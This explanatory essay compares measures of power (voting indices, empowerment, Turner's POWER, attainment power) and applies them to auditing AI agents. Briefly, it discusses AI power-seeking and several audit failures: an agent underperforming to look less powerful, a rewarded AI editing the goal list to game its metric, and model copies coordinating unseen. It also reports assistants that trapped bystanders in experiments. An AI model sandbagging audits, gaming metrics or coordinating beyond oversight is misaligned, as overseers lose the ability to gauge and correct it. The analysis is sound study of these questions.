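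Some evidence supports the indices. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people controlled blocks of votes and traded support in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the power the experimenters measured, while other indices and simple vote shares did not. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by Leech of large companies with a few big shareholders and many small ones. The Banzhaf index matched expert judgement of the big shareholders' power much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did. Neither result supports modelling votes in mass elections as coin tosses.

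One remedy is to replace the coin tosses with probabilities estimated from past votes. This works as long as the member being measured votes independently of the others, even if the others' votes are correlated. That member's chance of being pivotal then still equals the rate at which a proposal's chance of passing rises with the member's chance of voting yes.

When votes are not independent, the chance of being pivotal can be a badly misleading measure of power. *Discussion topic* describes five people who decide by majority and never split three to two, with the 12 other patterns of votes equally likely. Nobody is ever pivotal, so everyone's measured power is zero, yet it would be absurd to call all five powerless when their votes determine every result. Counting how often each person wins is no better, because a powerless member who happens to agree with a dictator wins just as often as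 the dictator. *Discussion topic* suggests that the concept of power behind these measures may be "too individualistic".

### Five copies of one model

This problem is hard to avoid with AI systems, because several members can be copies of the same model. Suppose identical copies hold five of nine seats and people hold the other four. The copies read the same papers and always vote alike, yes half the time and no half the time. Each person votes by tossing a coin. The copies have a majority, so as a bloc they are a dictator with a measure of 1.

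Now consider one copy. If all five copies vote yes, switching one to no leaves four yes votes plus whatever the people add. The proposal fails only if all four people vote no, which happens with probability 1/16. The same holds in reverse when the copies vote no. The possible measures of this copy's power range from nothing to everything:

| What is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance that one copy is pivotal, if all nine members tossed separate coins | 0.273 |
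| Chance that changing one copy's vote alone changes the outcome | 1/16 = 0.0625 |
| One copy's control | 0 bits |
| One copy's informativeness | 1 bit |
| Blind empowerment of someone who can set only this copy's vote | 0.003 bits |
| Empowerment of someone who can set all five copies' votes | 1 bit |

Diskin and Koppel designed control and informativeness to work when votes depend on one another. Control is zero here because anyone who knows how the other four copies voted already knows the outcome. Informativeness is 1 bit because this copy's vote reveals how all five voted. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how much one copy can change.

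The relevant figure depends on what someone might alter. If an intruder tampers with the papers that one copy reads, the agent is that copy, and the outcome changes one time in sixteen. If the developer releases an update that changes how all five copies vote, the agent is the model, and the outcome changes every time. Neither voting power indices nor empowerment provides a way to choose the agent, because somebody has to decide who counts as one agent before listing the members of a simple voting game or the possible actions in an empowerment calculation.

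This matters even if the copies don't always agree. Suppose the model leans towards yes or no on each proposal, and each copy independently follows that lean nine times in ten. A proposal then passes 95% of the time when the lean is yes and 5% when it is no. The shared lean shifts the chance of passing by 0.90, even though the copies disagree among themselves in about four votes out of ten. An auditor who looked only for members that always vote together would miss the shared lean.

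The standard calculation gives Luxembourg zero voting power in the early European Community. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* supposes instead that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which cooperated closely, settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes as a bloc. Luxembourg's measure then rises to 0.1875, the same as Belgium's and the Netherlands'. An auditor can ask whether governments have such an agreement, but copies of a model can vote alike without one.

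### Outcomes that nobody could change alone

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that the error lies in the idea of being pivotal. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* uses the rule from the quarrel between Bob and Cat, under which Ann and at least one of the others must vote yes. Suppose all three vote no. None could have passed the proposal by switching alone, so none is pivotal, but their votes still caused its defeat. Abizadeh compares this to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Each helps to cause the death, even though the other's shot alone would have killed the victim.

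Abizadeh's *Recursive Measure* therefore gives partial credit. In each pattern of votes, a member on the losing side gets 0 and a pivotal member gets 1. A member who is on the winning side but not pivotal gets the average of its credits in all the patterns that could result from one member of the winning side switching without changing the outcome. If the member is still on the winning side but not pivotal in one of those patterns, its credit there is calculated the same way. A member's power is its average credit over all patterns of votes, weighted by their probabilities.

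When Ann, Bob and Cat all vote no, any one of them could switch to yes and the proposal would still fail. Each voter's credit is the average over these three possible switches. Ann would be pivotal if Bob or Cat had switched, and gets nothing if she switched herself, so her credit is 2/3. Bob would be pivotal only if Ann had switched, so his credit is 1/3, and Cat's is the same. If all patterns of votes are equally likely, Ann's power is 0.83 and Bob's and Cat's are 0.35 each. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives Ann 0.75 and the other two 0.25 each.

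The measure sensibly gives each of the five people who never split three to two a power of 0.6 instead of zero. It also avoids the paradoxes of quarrels and donations and meets several conditions about members with vetoes that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails.

Abizadeh's main motive is political: to explain why members of permanent minorities can have less power than others even though their votes carry equal weight. Suppose four members of a council of five always vote together and the fifth always opposes them. Nobody is pivotal, so counting pivotal positions gives everyone zero. The Recursive Measure gives 0.75 to each member of the majority and zero to the fifth.

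Critics reply, using Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck, that the fifth member is unlucky rather than weak. No member of the majority can change the result alone either, and the fifth would win every vote by coming to agree with the others. A measure that gives credit only to winners counts luck as well as power, and Penrose took care to exclude luck.

One can also accept the point about the assassins but treat it as a point about responsibility. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, propose a separate measure of responsibility for a single past vote. Responsibility concerns who helped cause an outcome, while power concerns what someone could bring about. Both assassins are responsible for the death, but neither could have saved the victim by not shooting.

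In the council with five copies, the Recursive Measure gives each copy a power of 0.73, which reflects the copies' dominance much better than 1/16 does. But it gives each of the four people 0.34, because a person who votes the same way as the copies shares the credit for the result. The four people cannot change any outcome, even by voting together. If the auditor enters the copies as one member with five votes, each person's power drops to zero.

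## Is wide influence the same as being able to reach one's goals?

Empowerment counts every difference an agent can make to the state of the world, whether or not anyone thinks it important, whereas a town council votes only on matters that somebody thought worth a vote. Someone who can arrange the icons on a screen in a thousand ways therefore has about ten bits of empowerment, while someone who can turn a hospital's water on or off has one.

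The gap between influence and the ability to reach one's goals widens in a more detailed world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. The number of histories a person could produce multiplies with every extra step, but the list of things they might want stays short.

### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this worry with a small example. A person stands in a hub connected to four rooms and wants to be in one particular room. The hub also has a board of seven switches that control nothing. A robot can either open the rooms and freeze the board, or lock the rooms and free the board. The person then has three steps.

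With the board free, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each of the three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step and stay there, or never enter one, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore free the board and lock all four rooms, even though the person might want to enter one.

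| | Board free, rooms locked | Rooms open, board frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, full trajectory | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, final state | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goals within reach | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Counting only final states still gives the board a higher score than the person, because three flips can produce 64 different board positions and the person can end up in only five places. On full trajectories, the board scores higher at any horizon if it has at least one more switch than there are goals, and the gap grows without limit as the board or the horizon grows.

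The same error would affect an audit of the town's agent. Suppose the agent controls the hospital's water valve and twenty indicator lights, which it can set in any combination. It then has 21 bits of empowerment over the final state. Giving up the lights would reduce this to 1 bit, while giving up the valve would reduce it only to 20 bits.

An auditor could leave the lights out of the description of the state, but this works only because the auditor has decided which outcomes matter, and that is a judgement about goals.

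### The same information, the wrong results

One way to include goals is to measure how much a person's behavior reveals about what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define *goal revelation* as the mutual information between a person's goal and the resulting trajectory. In their example, it is 0 bits when the board is free, because every attempt to enter a room fails in the same way. It is 2 bits when the rooms are open, because the room a person enters shows which of the four goals they have.

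Goal revelation gets the board right, but it can't distinguish success from consistent failure. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and presses the matching button. The interface delivers the right outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal with certainty 90% of the time and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each button delivers the other's outcome, the person never gets what they want, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because a consistently wrong outcome identifies the goal as well as the right one does.

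Empowerment doesn't change either, just as it didn't when the pump switch was relabelled. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that no quantity that stays the same when the labels on goals are swapped can guarantee that anyone attains any goal.

The person in this example keeps pressing the button that ought to work because they don't know the buttons were swapped. They have as much influence as before, since someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and do just as well. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the world really responds, from subjective empowerment, calculated from how the agent believes it responds. A person who trusts the labels has the same amount of both, so neither number reflects their mistaken belief about which button does what.

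Effective empowerment is no better guide to success. *Active Inference* borrows an example from Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment. A footballer with the ball could send it in many directions and so has high potential empowerment. In front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one option worth taking, so effective empowerment is low when the player is most likely to succeed.

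### Turner's POWER

The literature on AI takeover, as Bales describes it, already ties power to goals: power is roughly whatever helps with a wide range of objectives. POWER, the measure that Turner's group prefers to empowerment, puts this into a formula. A reward function R gives every state a number, and V*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s when the agent multiplies rewards by γ for each step of delay. Then

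POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average runs over some probability distribution of reward functions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets a reward of 0.5 on average. An agent that can move in one step to any of k states and stay there gets the largest of k random numbers, which averages k/(k + 1).

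| States the agent can settle in | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3.17 bits |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 bits |

As the number of options grows, POWER levels off much sooner than empowerment. Under this distribution, a penalty on POWER would increase more when an agent goes from one option to two than when it goes from nine to ninety-nine.

Unlike final-state empowerment, POWER distinguishes the linked choice of contractor and pipes from the free one. If each contractor and each kind of pipe has a random reward between 0 and 1 and both months count equally, the best plan's reward averages 0.667 a month when the choices are free and 0.617 when they are linked.

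But averaging over goals removes the useless switches only if the goals are sensible. Suppose every board position has its own random reward, the person can act for as long as they like, and γ is close to 1. POWER is then 0.992 with the board free, since the person can settle in the best of 128 positions, and 0.833 with the rooms open. If rewards depend only on where the person is, the ranking reverses, with 0.5 for the free board and 0.833 for the open rooms.

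*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. A distribution that rewards only a dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER. But the paper also proves a symmetry theorem for cases where one state's options include a copy of another's. Among all the ways of reshuffling which state gets which reward in any given distribution, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. This supports the claim that power helps with most goals in a mathematical sense, but a goal about the position of a switch has the same weight in that count as a goal about a hospital.

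Turner applies the same idea to resources in an informal argument. Someone with a million dollars and two years can reach far more end states than someone with a thousand dollars and two months, so most goals should favour getting the money. But an optimal agent does not always head for the state with the most POWER. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example where a longer route keeps three destinations open and has a POWER of 3/4, while a shorter route keeps two open and has a POWER of 2/3. The shorter route is still best under two-thirds of reward functions.

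A more practical difficulty is that POWER assumes the agent acts optimally. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* raises this objection and suggests replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Empowerment has the same problem, because it also takes a maximum over everything the agent could do.

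### Attainment power

Attainment power is based on what someone would actually achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed it for people whose power an AI system should preserve, but the formula applies to any agent. Calculating it requires a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would act to pursue each one. A goal is defined as the set of states that satisfy it, such as all the states in which a certain street has water.

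For each goal g, the model gives an attainment probability C(s, g), calculated step by step:

- if the goal holds in s, C(s, g) = 1
- if everything ends in s and the goal doesn't hold, C(s, g) = 0
- otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

The average uses the probabilities that apply when the person pursues g and everyone else behaves as modelled. C is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. If a goal takes two steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.8, a failure ends the attempt and γ = 0.9, then C = 0.9² × 0.8² ≈ 0.52.

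Attainment power combines these figures over all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of attainment power. With the rooms open and no discounting, the person in the hub has 2 bits. With the rooms locked, every C is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring that the current state always satisfy some goal, which keeps attainment power at or above zero. The examples below follow Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who drop that requirement.

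The exponent ζ determines how much a goal counts if you can reach it only some of the time. Suppose that in one case you choose between two certain outcomes, and in another you choose between two coin tosses that have no results in common. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. If ζ = 1, attainment power is also 1 bit in both, because the tosses offer four goals with probability 1/2 each, which add up to two. If ζ = 2, attainment power is 1 bit for the certain outcomes and 0 for the tosses.

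On the slippery floor, where an agent picks one of five cells and may land in another, the figures for one step without discounting are:

| Chance of landing in the chosen cell | Empowerment | Attainment power, ζ = 1 | Attainment power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 0.8 | 1.20 bits | 2.00 bits | 1.68 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.32 bits | 1.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 0.2 (pure chance) | 0 bits | 0 bits | −2.32 bits |

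### What the axioms force

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from axioms. Those on how to combine goals do the following work:

| Axioms | In plain words | What they force |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality, continuity and monotonicity, independence, unreachable goals | Names of goals don't matter; making any goal more attainable raises power, without jumps; a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which ranks higher; adding a goal nobody can reach changes nothing | I = F(Σ f(C)), with F and f continuous and increasing |
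| Reliability preference | Shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f is strictly convex |
| Delay invariance | Discounting all goals equally doesn't change which state ranks higher | f is a power, C^ζ with ζ > 1 |
| Composition additivity | Power over two unconnected worlds is the sum of the power over each | F is a logarithm |

Six further axioms concern a single goal. C must depend only on how likely each course of events is. It must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, 1 when the goal already holds, and less than 1 otherwise. At each step, C may depend only on how attainable the goal will be at the next step, and that dependence must be continuous and increasing. A branch that two situations share must not affect which situation is better for the goal. By the theorem that underlies expected utility, C must then be some transformation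 of an average of transformed values of C at the next step.

These axioms do not require the plain discounted probability. Heitzig and Potham say they choose it because it is the simplest form that fits. They also choose the exponent, ζ. If each of k goals comes about with probability 1/k whatever the person does, attainment power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. With ζ = 2, this is −log₂ k, the negative of what complete control would give. They find this symmetry natural, but it is hard to see why a measure of power must have it.

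The formula is also older than the axioms. Heitzig and Potham (2025) already used it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and called the choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". This earlier use doesn't count against the axioms, but they need to be convincing on their own.

Reliability preference is the axiom most open to dispute. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of attaining whichever of two goals they pursue. A change in the world then raises the chance for the first goal to 90% and lowers the chance for the second to 10%. With ζ = 2, attainment power rises from −1 bit to −0.29, even though someone who wanted the second goal has lost most of their chance. The average chance of success is still 50%, so the measured gain comes entirely from the axiom.

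### Axioms for goals and axioms for votes

Some of these conditions closely resemble those for voting power indices. Neutrality requires all goals to be treated alike, as anonymity does for voters. An unreachable goal adds nothing to a person's power, just as a member who is never pivotal has no power. Under independence, each goal's contribution doesn't depend on the other goals, much as the transfer axiom requires that the effect of a new winning coalition not depend on which coalitions could already win.

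In voting theory, the last axiom sets the scale by fixing the sum of all the members' power. Composition additivity sets it by comparing one person's power across unconnected worlds, without involving anyone else's power. Attainment power therefore can't produce the paradoxes that come from dividing by a changing total, such as a member's normalised index rising after they give a vote away.

Each complete set of voting axioms is satisfied by exactly one power index, but the axioms for attainment power still leave someone to choose the exponent, the discount rate and the list of goals.

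Like the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, attainment power can be read directly as a probability if ζ = 1 and there is no discounting. Dividing 2^I by the number of goals then gives the chance that a person with a randomly chosen goal attains it. With ζ = 2, the same calculation gives the chance of succeeding in both of two independent attempts, which fewer people will have reason to care about.

With ζ = 1, attainment power even reproduces the Penrose-Banzhaf ranking when members vote without seeing the other votes, which are decided by fair coin tosses, and the two goals are that the proposal passes and that it fails. A member attains these goals with probabilities A + PB/2 and 1 − A + PB/2, where A is again the chance that a proposal passes and PB is the member's Penrose-Banzhaf measure. The probabilities add up to 1 + PB, so attainment power is log₂(1 + PB), which rises with PB.

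| Voter | Penrose-Banzhaf | Blind empowerment | Attainment power, ζ = 1 | Attainment power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three, unanimity | 0.250 | 0.145 bits | 0.322 bits | 0.087 bits |
| One of seven, majority | 0.313 | 0.072 bits | 0.392 bits | −0.215 bits |
| AI with three of nine seats, majority | 0.781 | 0.502 bits | 0.833 bits | 0.666 bits |

With ζ = 2, the order of the first two voters flips, as it does for blind empowerment. A member with a veto can be certain of defeating a proposal, and the higher exponent gives more weight to certainty. The axioms don't fix ζ, so they don't determine whether a veto counts for more than a slightly better chance of tipping an ordinary vote.

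### From attainment up to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the measures in a chain:

floor from attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

The third quantity is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory as they pursue their goals. It can't exceed empowerment, at the right-hand end, because empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, including the person's actual behaviour. The middle step holds because a goal affects the world only through what the person does, so the trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than it receives from the actions.

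For the left-hand end, imagine an observer who watches the trajectory and guesses whichever goal it satisfies. If no trajectory satisfies two goals, the observer is right at least as often as the person succeeds. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result of information theory, limits how uncertain someone who guesses right that often can remain. With N equally likely goals, none of which holds at the start, the floor is

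B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I / N,

and h is the entropy of a biased coin, as before. The number e is the highest error rate the observer could have. If e is above (N − 1)/N, the rate for random guessing, the floor is zero. For attainment power from zero upwards, B rises whenever I rises, and it reaches log₂ N when every goal is certain.

Empowerment is an upper bound on B but not on attainment power. On the slippery floor with an 80% chance of success and ζ = 1, attainment power is 2 bits, while empowerment and B are both 1.20 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that attainment power is at least as large as empowerment in one-step problems where every outcome is a goal, the person chooses perfectly and ζ = 1. The two theorems are compatible because B converts attainment power into information and deducts the observer's remaining uncertainty.

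Neither implication holds in reverse. With the switchboard free, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but reveals nothing about their goal. With the wires swapped, the person reveals 0.9 bits about their goal but attains nothing. So a person with high attainment power must have some empowerment, but a person with high empowerment may be unable to attain anything they want.

To protect people's power, one needs a measure that can't be high while they fail at everything, and only attainment power meets that condition. To limit an AI agent's power, one can cap its empowerment, because low empowerment limits how often the agent can attain its goals. For example, an agent with 0.1 bits of empowerment and two equally likely, mutually exclusive goals can attain the goal it is given at most about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by luck. The cap is crude because it also restricts influence that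 nobody minds, but it does restrict the influence that people worry about, provided that the state and the horizon used to measure empowerment cover it.

### Fifty thousand random states

The switchboard and the swapped wires are designed to make the measures disagree. To compare the measures in environments that weren't designed this way, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random ones with 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses one of eight actions, which lead to five outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome can be the goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve it.

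The chain held in all 50,000 states. Mean empowerment was 0.585 bits, mean goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the mean floor was 0.274 bits. With ζ = 1, mean attainment power was 1.228 bits, more than twice the mean empowerment.

Noise in the environments was the main reason that outcomes revealed so little about the goals. Identifying one of five equally likely goals takes 2.32 bits. On average, 1.687 bits were lost because different actions could lead to the same outcome, and only 0.138 bits because two goals called for the same action.

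The paper compares rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Since the floor rises with attainment power, ranking states by either gives the same order.

| Measures compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Agree on the best of 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 88% | 57.8% |
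| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | 79% | – |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip. This slightly understates the agreement, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

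The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. These environments also had no useless switches or swapped wires, both of which are common in the real world. The correlations are therefore better read as a favourable case than as an estimate for deployed systems.

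### Whose goals, and how many?

Attainment power does not count the useless switches only because someone left switch positions off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list is open to mistakes and manipulation, since it may split some goals into many more variants than others. Suppose a resident can make sure that their street has water, and can also turn each of three lamps on or off. If the list replaces "the street has water" with eight versions, one for each setting of the lamps, the resident's attainment power rises by 3 bits though nothing in the street has changed. An AI system that was rewarded for people's attainment power and could edit the list would have an easy way to raise its reward. A system penalized for its own attainment power would score better if the list left out the goals it could reach.

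As an alternative to a separate list of goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest counting every state in the model as a goal. But then the useless switches count again. If every final state in the hub example is a goal, attainment power is 6 bits with the board free and 2.32 bits with the rooms open, the same as empowerment. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to hold them. This would give lamp settings little weight, but the AI system would have to form beliefs about what people want, which Heitzig and Potham designed the measure partly to avoid.

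Goals that overlap cause a different problem. Suppose the goals are for each of eight streets to have water, and the town's agent keeps all eight supplied whatever anyone does. A councillor with no influence attains all eight goals and, without discounting, scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Barry would have called her a passive beneficiary. If the goals exclude one another, only one can come about regardless of what she does, so she scores log₂ 1, which is zero. For overlapping goals, the figure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate from logged data avoids the error by correcting for chance.

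The other drawback of attainment power is that it needs a model of human behaviour. Suppose a person faces a menu of k options, each of which attains a different goal, and is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. With ζ = 2, their attainment power is 0.70 bits for two options, 1.34 for eight and −0.53 for a hundred. Their empowerment, which assumes they make no such mistakes, is 1, 3 and 6.64 bits. Attainment power gives the more believable account of a person lost in a long menu, but someone has to estimate the factor of nine. If the estimate is too high, people will seem to have power that they can't use. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system's models of the world and of human behaviour could become convenient but inaccurate, and that its decisions would then rest on "wishful thinking".

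For an AI agent, the model must predict how well the agent would pursue goals it may never have had. An auditor could test the agent on some of those goals, but an agent that did not try hard would appear to have less attainment power than it does. It is harder for an agent to lower its measured potential empowerment this way, because that measure depends on what the agent's actions could do, not on how well it chooses among them.

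## How does one agent's measured power depend on what the others do?

A resident can open or shut a tap, but water flows only if the town's agent is running the pump. The resident's empowerment over whether water flows is 1 bit if the pump always runs and zero if it never runs, even though the resident and the tap are the same in both cases.

In a Markov game the next state depends on everyone's actions, so nobody can calculate one agent's empowerment without assuming something about how the others behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write the probability that a person's action a leads to state s′ as

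p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the AI's possible actions b,

where P gives the rules of the world and π is the AI's policy. The person's empowerment is the capacity of this averaged channel.

| How the agent runs the pump | Resident's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Always on | 1 bit |
| On nine times in ten, at random | 0.76 bits |
| On half the time, at random | 0.32 bits |
| Never on | 0 bits |

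The AI's power depends on people in the same way. Suppose an operator must approve each of the AI's orders to start a pump, and she refuses one in ten at random. The AI then has 0.76 bits of empowerment over the pump. If she begins approving every order without checking, its empowerment rises to 1 bit, even though the AI did nothing to cause the change.

### Actual, random or hostile

Using the others' actual policies gives the most accurate figure for the present, but it requires knowing what they do in each situation, not just how often they do it. An agent that shuts off the pump whenever the resident opens the tap leaves the resident unable to get water, even if the pump runs for most of the day. The figure can also become outdated as soon as a developer updates the agent.

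Treating the other agents as random requires no data. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure does this by treating every combination of the other members' votes as equally likely. In the tap example, this assumption gives 0.32 bits, which is too low if the pump is reliable and too high if the agent has shut it off for good.

Assuming that the others are hostile shows how much influence an agent would keep if everyone else tried to take that influence away. On the nine-seat council, five votes are enough to pass a proposal, so the six people can cancel the influence of an AI with three seats by all voting yes. Only a member with a majority of the votes would keep any influence.

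A different hostile test checks which goals an agent could achieve if the others knew its goal and opposed it. According to a comment on Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Turner first thought of defining power among several agents this way but decided that it wasn't quite right. The test detects vetoes, such as the one an AI with three seats has when the council needs seven votes. The AI's empowerment against hostile colleagues is still zero, because they can all vote no, and then its votes can't change the outcome.

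In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), a hostile computer-controlled game character tries to raise its own empowerment and lower the player's, but it models the player as choosing moves uniformly at random.

The cautious assumption about how others will behave depends on whose power is being measured. It is safer to assume that people will do as an AI asks when the aim is to limit the AI's power, and that the AI will obstruct people when the aim is to protect theirs. An auditor who assumed random behaviour in both cases could underestimate the AI's power and overestimate the people's.

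### Influence on another agent

Empowerment usually measures how much an agent's actions can influence the state of the world, or what the agent itself later perceives. *Transfer empowerment* measures how much one agent's actions can influence what another agent later perceives. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) uses it to design a companion for the player of a dungeon game.

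The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of a weighted sum:

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment from companion to player.

Guckelsberger and colleagues call this sum *coupled* empowerment, and found the weights by experiment. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of a room, because a narrow corridor would restrict its movement. Including transfer empowerment makes it follow the player down the corridor. Including the player's empowerment makes it shoot an enemy that threatens the player, even if that enemy is no danger to the companion.

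The companion also ran away from the player because it treated every action the player might take as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a "trust" assumption, under which the companion ignores player actions that would probably reduce its own empowerment to zero. This raised the companion's expected empowerment near the player, although the player was just as able to shoot it as before.

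Transfer empowerment measures how much one agent can affect what another perceives, whether or not this changes what the other does. If the town's agent can send a councillor either of two briefing papers, it has 1 bit of transfer empowerment even if she always ignores them. To measure the agent's power over her in Dahl's sense, we have to use the channel from its choice of paper to her vote. If she votes yes nine times in ten after one paper and one time in ten after the other, the agent has 0.53 bits of empowerment over her vote.

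### Agents that interfere with each other

*Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) found that two agents' empowerment in a grid world depended on how much they interacted and how much information they shared. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) developed a method that also works for large groups moving continuously.

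This method treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise. Each agent has a mix of actions that maximises its empowerment given the others' mixes. The algorithm updates these mixes one agent at a time until no agent can gain by changing its own, which is a *Nash equilibrium*. This adds a fourth assumption about the others, that they all maximise their own empowerment too. The mixes are used only to calculate the scores, so this assumption is no closer to the others' actual behaviour than the random one.

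Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic cord. Each agent could apply a turning force to its own pendulum, and its empowerment measured only its control over that pendulum's angle. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the strong agent usually held its pendulum upright and restricted the weak one through the cord. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. The strong agent got no reward for controlling the weak one and restricted it only as a result of seeking control over its own pendulum.

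When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left pendulum got upright in many cases where its agent was too weak to lift it alone.

The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. When no agent maximised empowerment, the flock settled on one direction and each agent's control over its heading fell. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100 where all the other agents maximised one leader's empowerment, the leader flew against the direction of the rest.

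Agents that coordinate can have more influence together than their separate scores suggest. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, studied a channel that works like a council of three in which one member votes by coin toss. The other two decide the outcome when they agree, and otherwise the coin does. Each of the two alone has a blind empowerment of 0.189 bits. Together they have 0.5 bits if they choose independently and 1 bit if they coordinate. In a numerical search of small channels, Capdepuy and colleagues found none in which coordination more than doubled a pair's capacity. An auditor who assumes that two AI agents act independently could therefore miss half of their combined influence.

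### When help for one person harms another

An assistant that increases one person's empowerment may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this with three agents: an assistant, the user it helps, and a bystander.

They add up the bystander's effective empowerment, looking H steps ahead, over the states that occur while the assistant follows policy π, giving later states less weight. If J(π) is the expected total, the *bystander disempowerment* that the assistant causes is

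D = J(reference policy) − J(assistant's policy).

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts at random, and H is 3.

Each experiment uses a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each follow a planned route to a goal cell and get a new goal when they reach it. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither got any reward for helping or harming the bystander.

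The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. The layouts are the same for both objectives, so the difference must come from the assistant's policy.

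The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes created a narrow gap and stood in it. An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never had a reason to go there.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because the definition counts any loss, however small. If the study also counted every loss, even a second random assistant would seem to disempower the bystander in about half the layouts, through sampling error alone. The 96% rate is far above that level, but the rates between 43% and 61% are close to it. In the two lowest cases, the bystander usually did at least as well as with a random assistant.

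The layouts are also unrepresentative of ordinary shared spaces, because the program that generates them always gives the assistant something to do by starting the user in a spot that boxes can block.

### Why freezing had opposite effects

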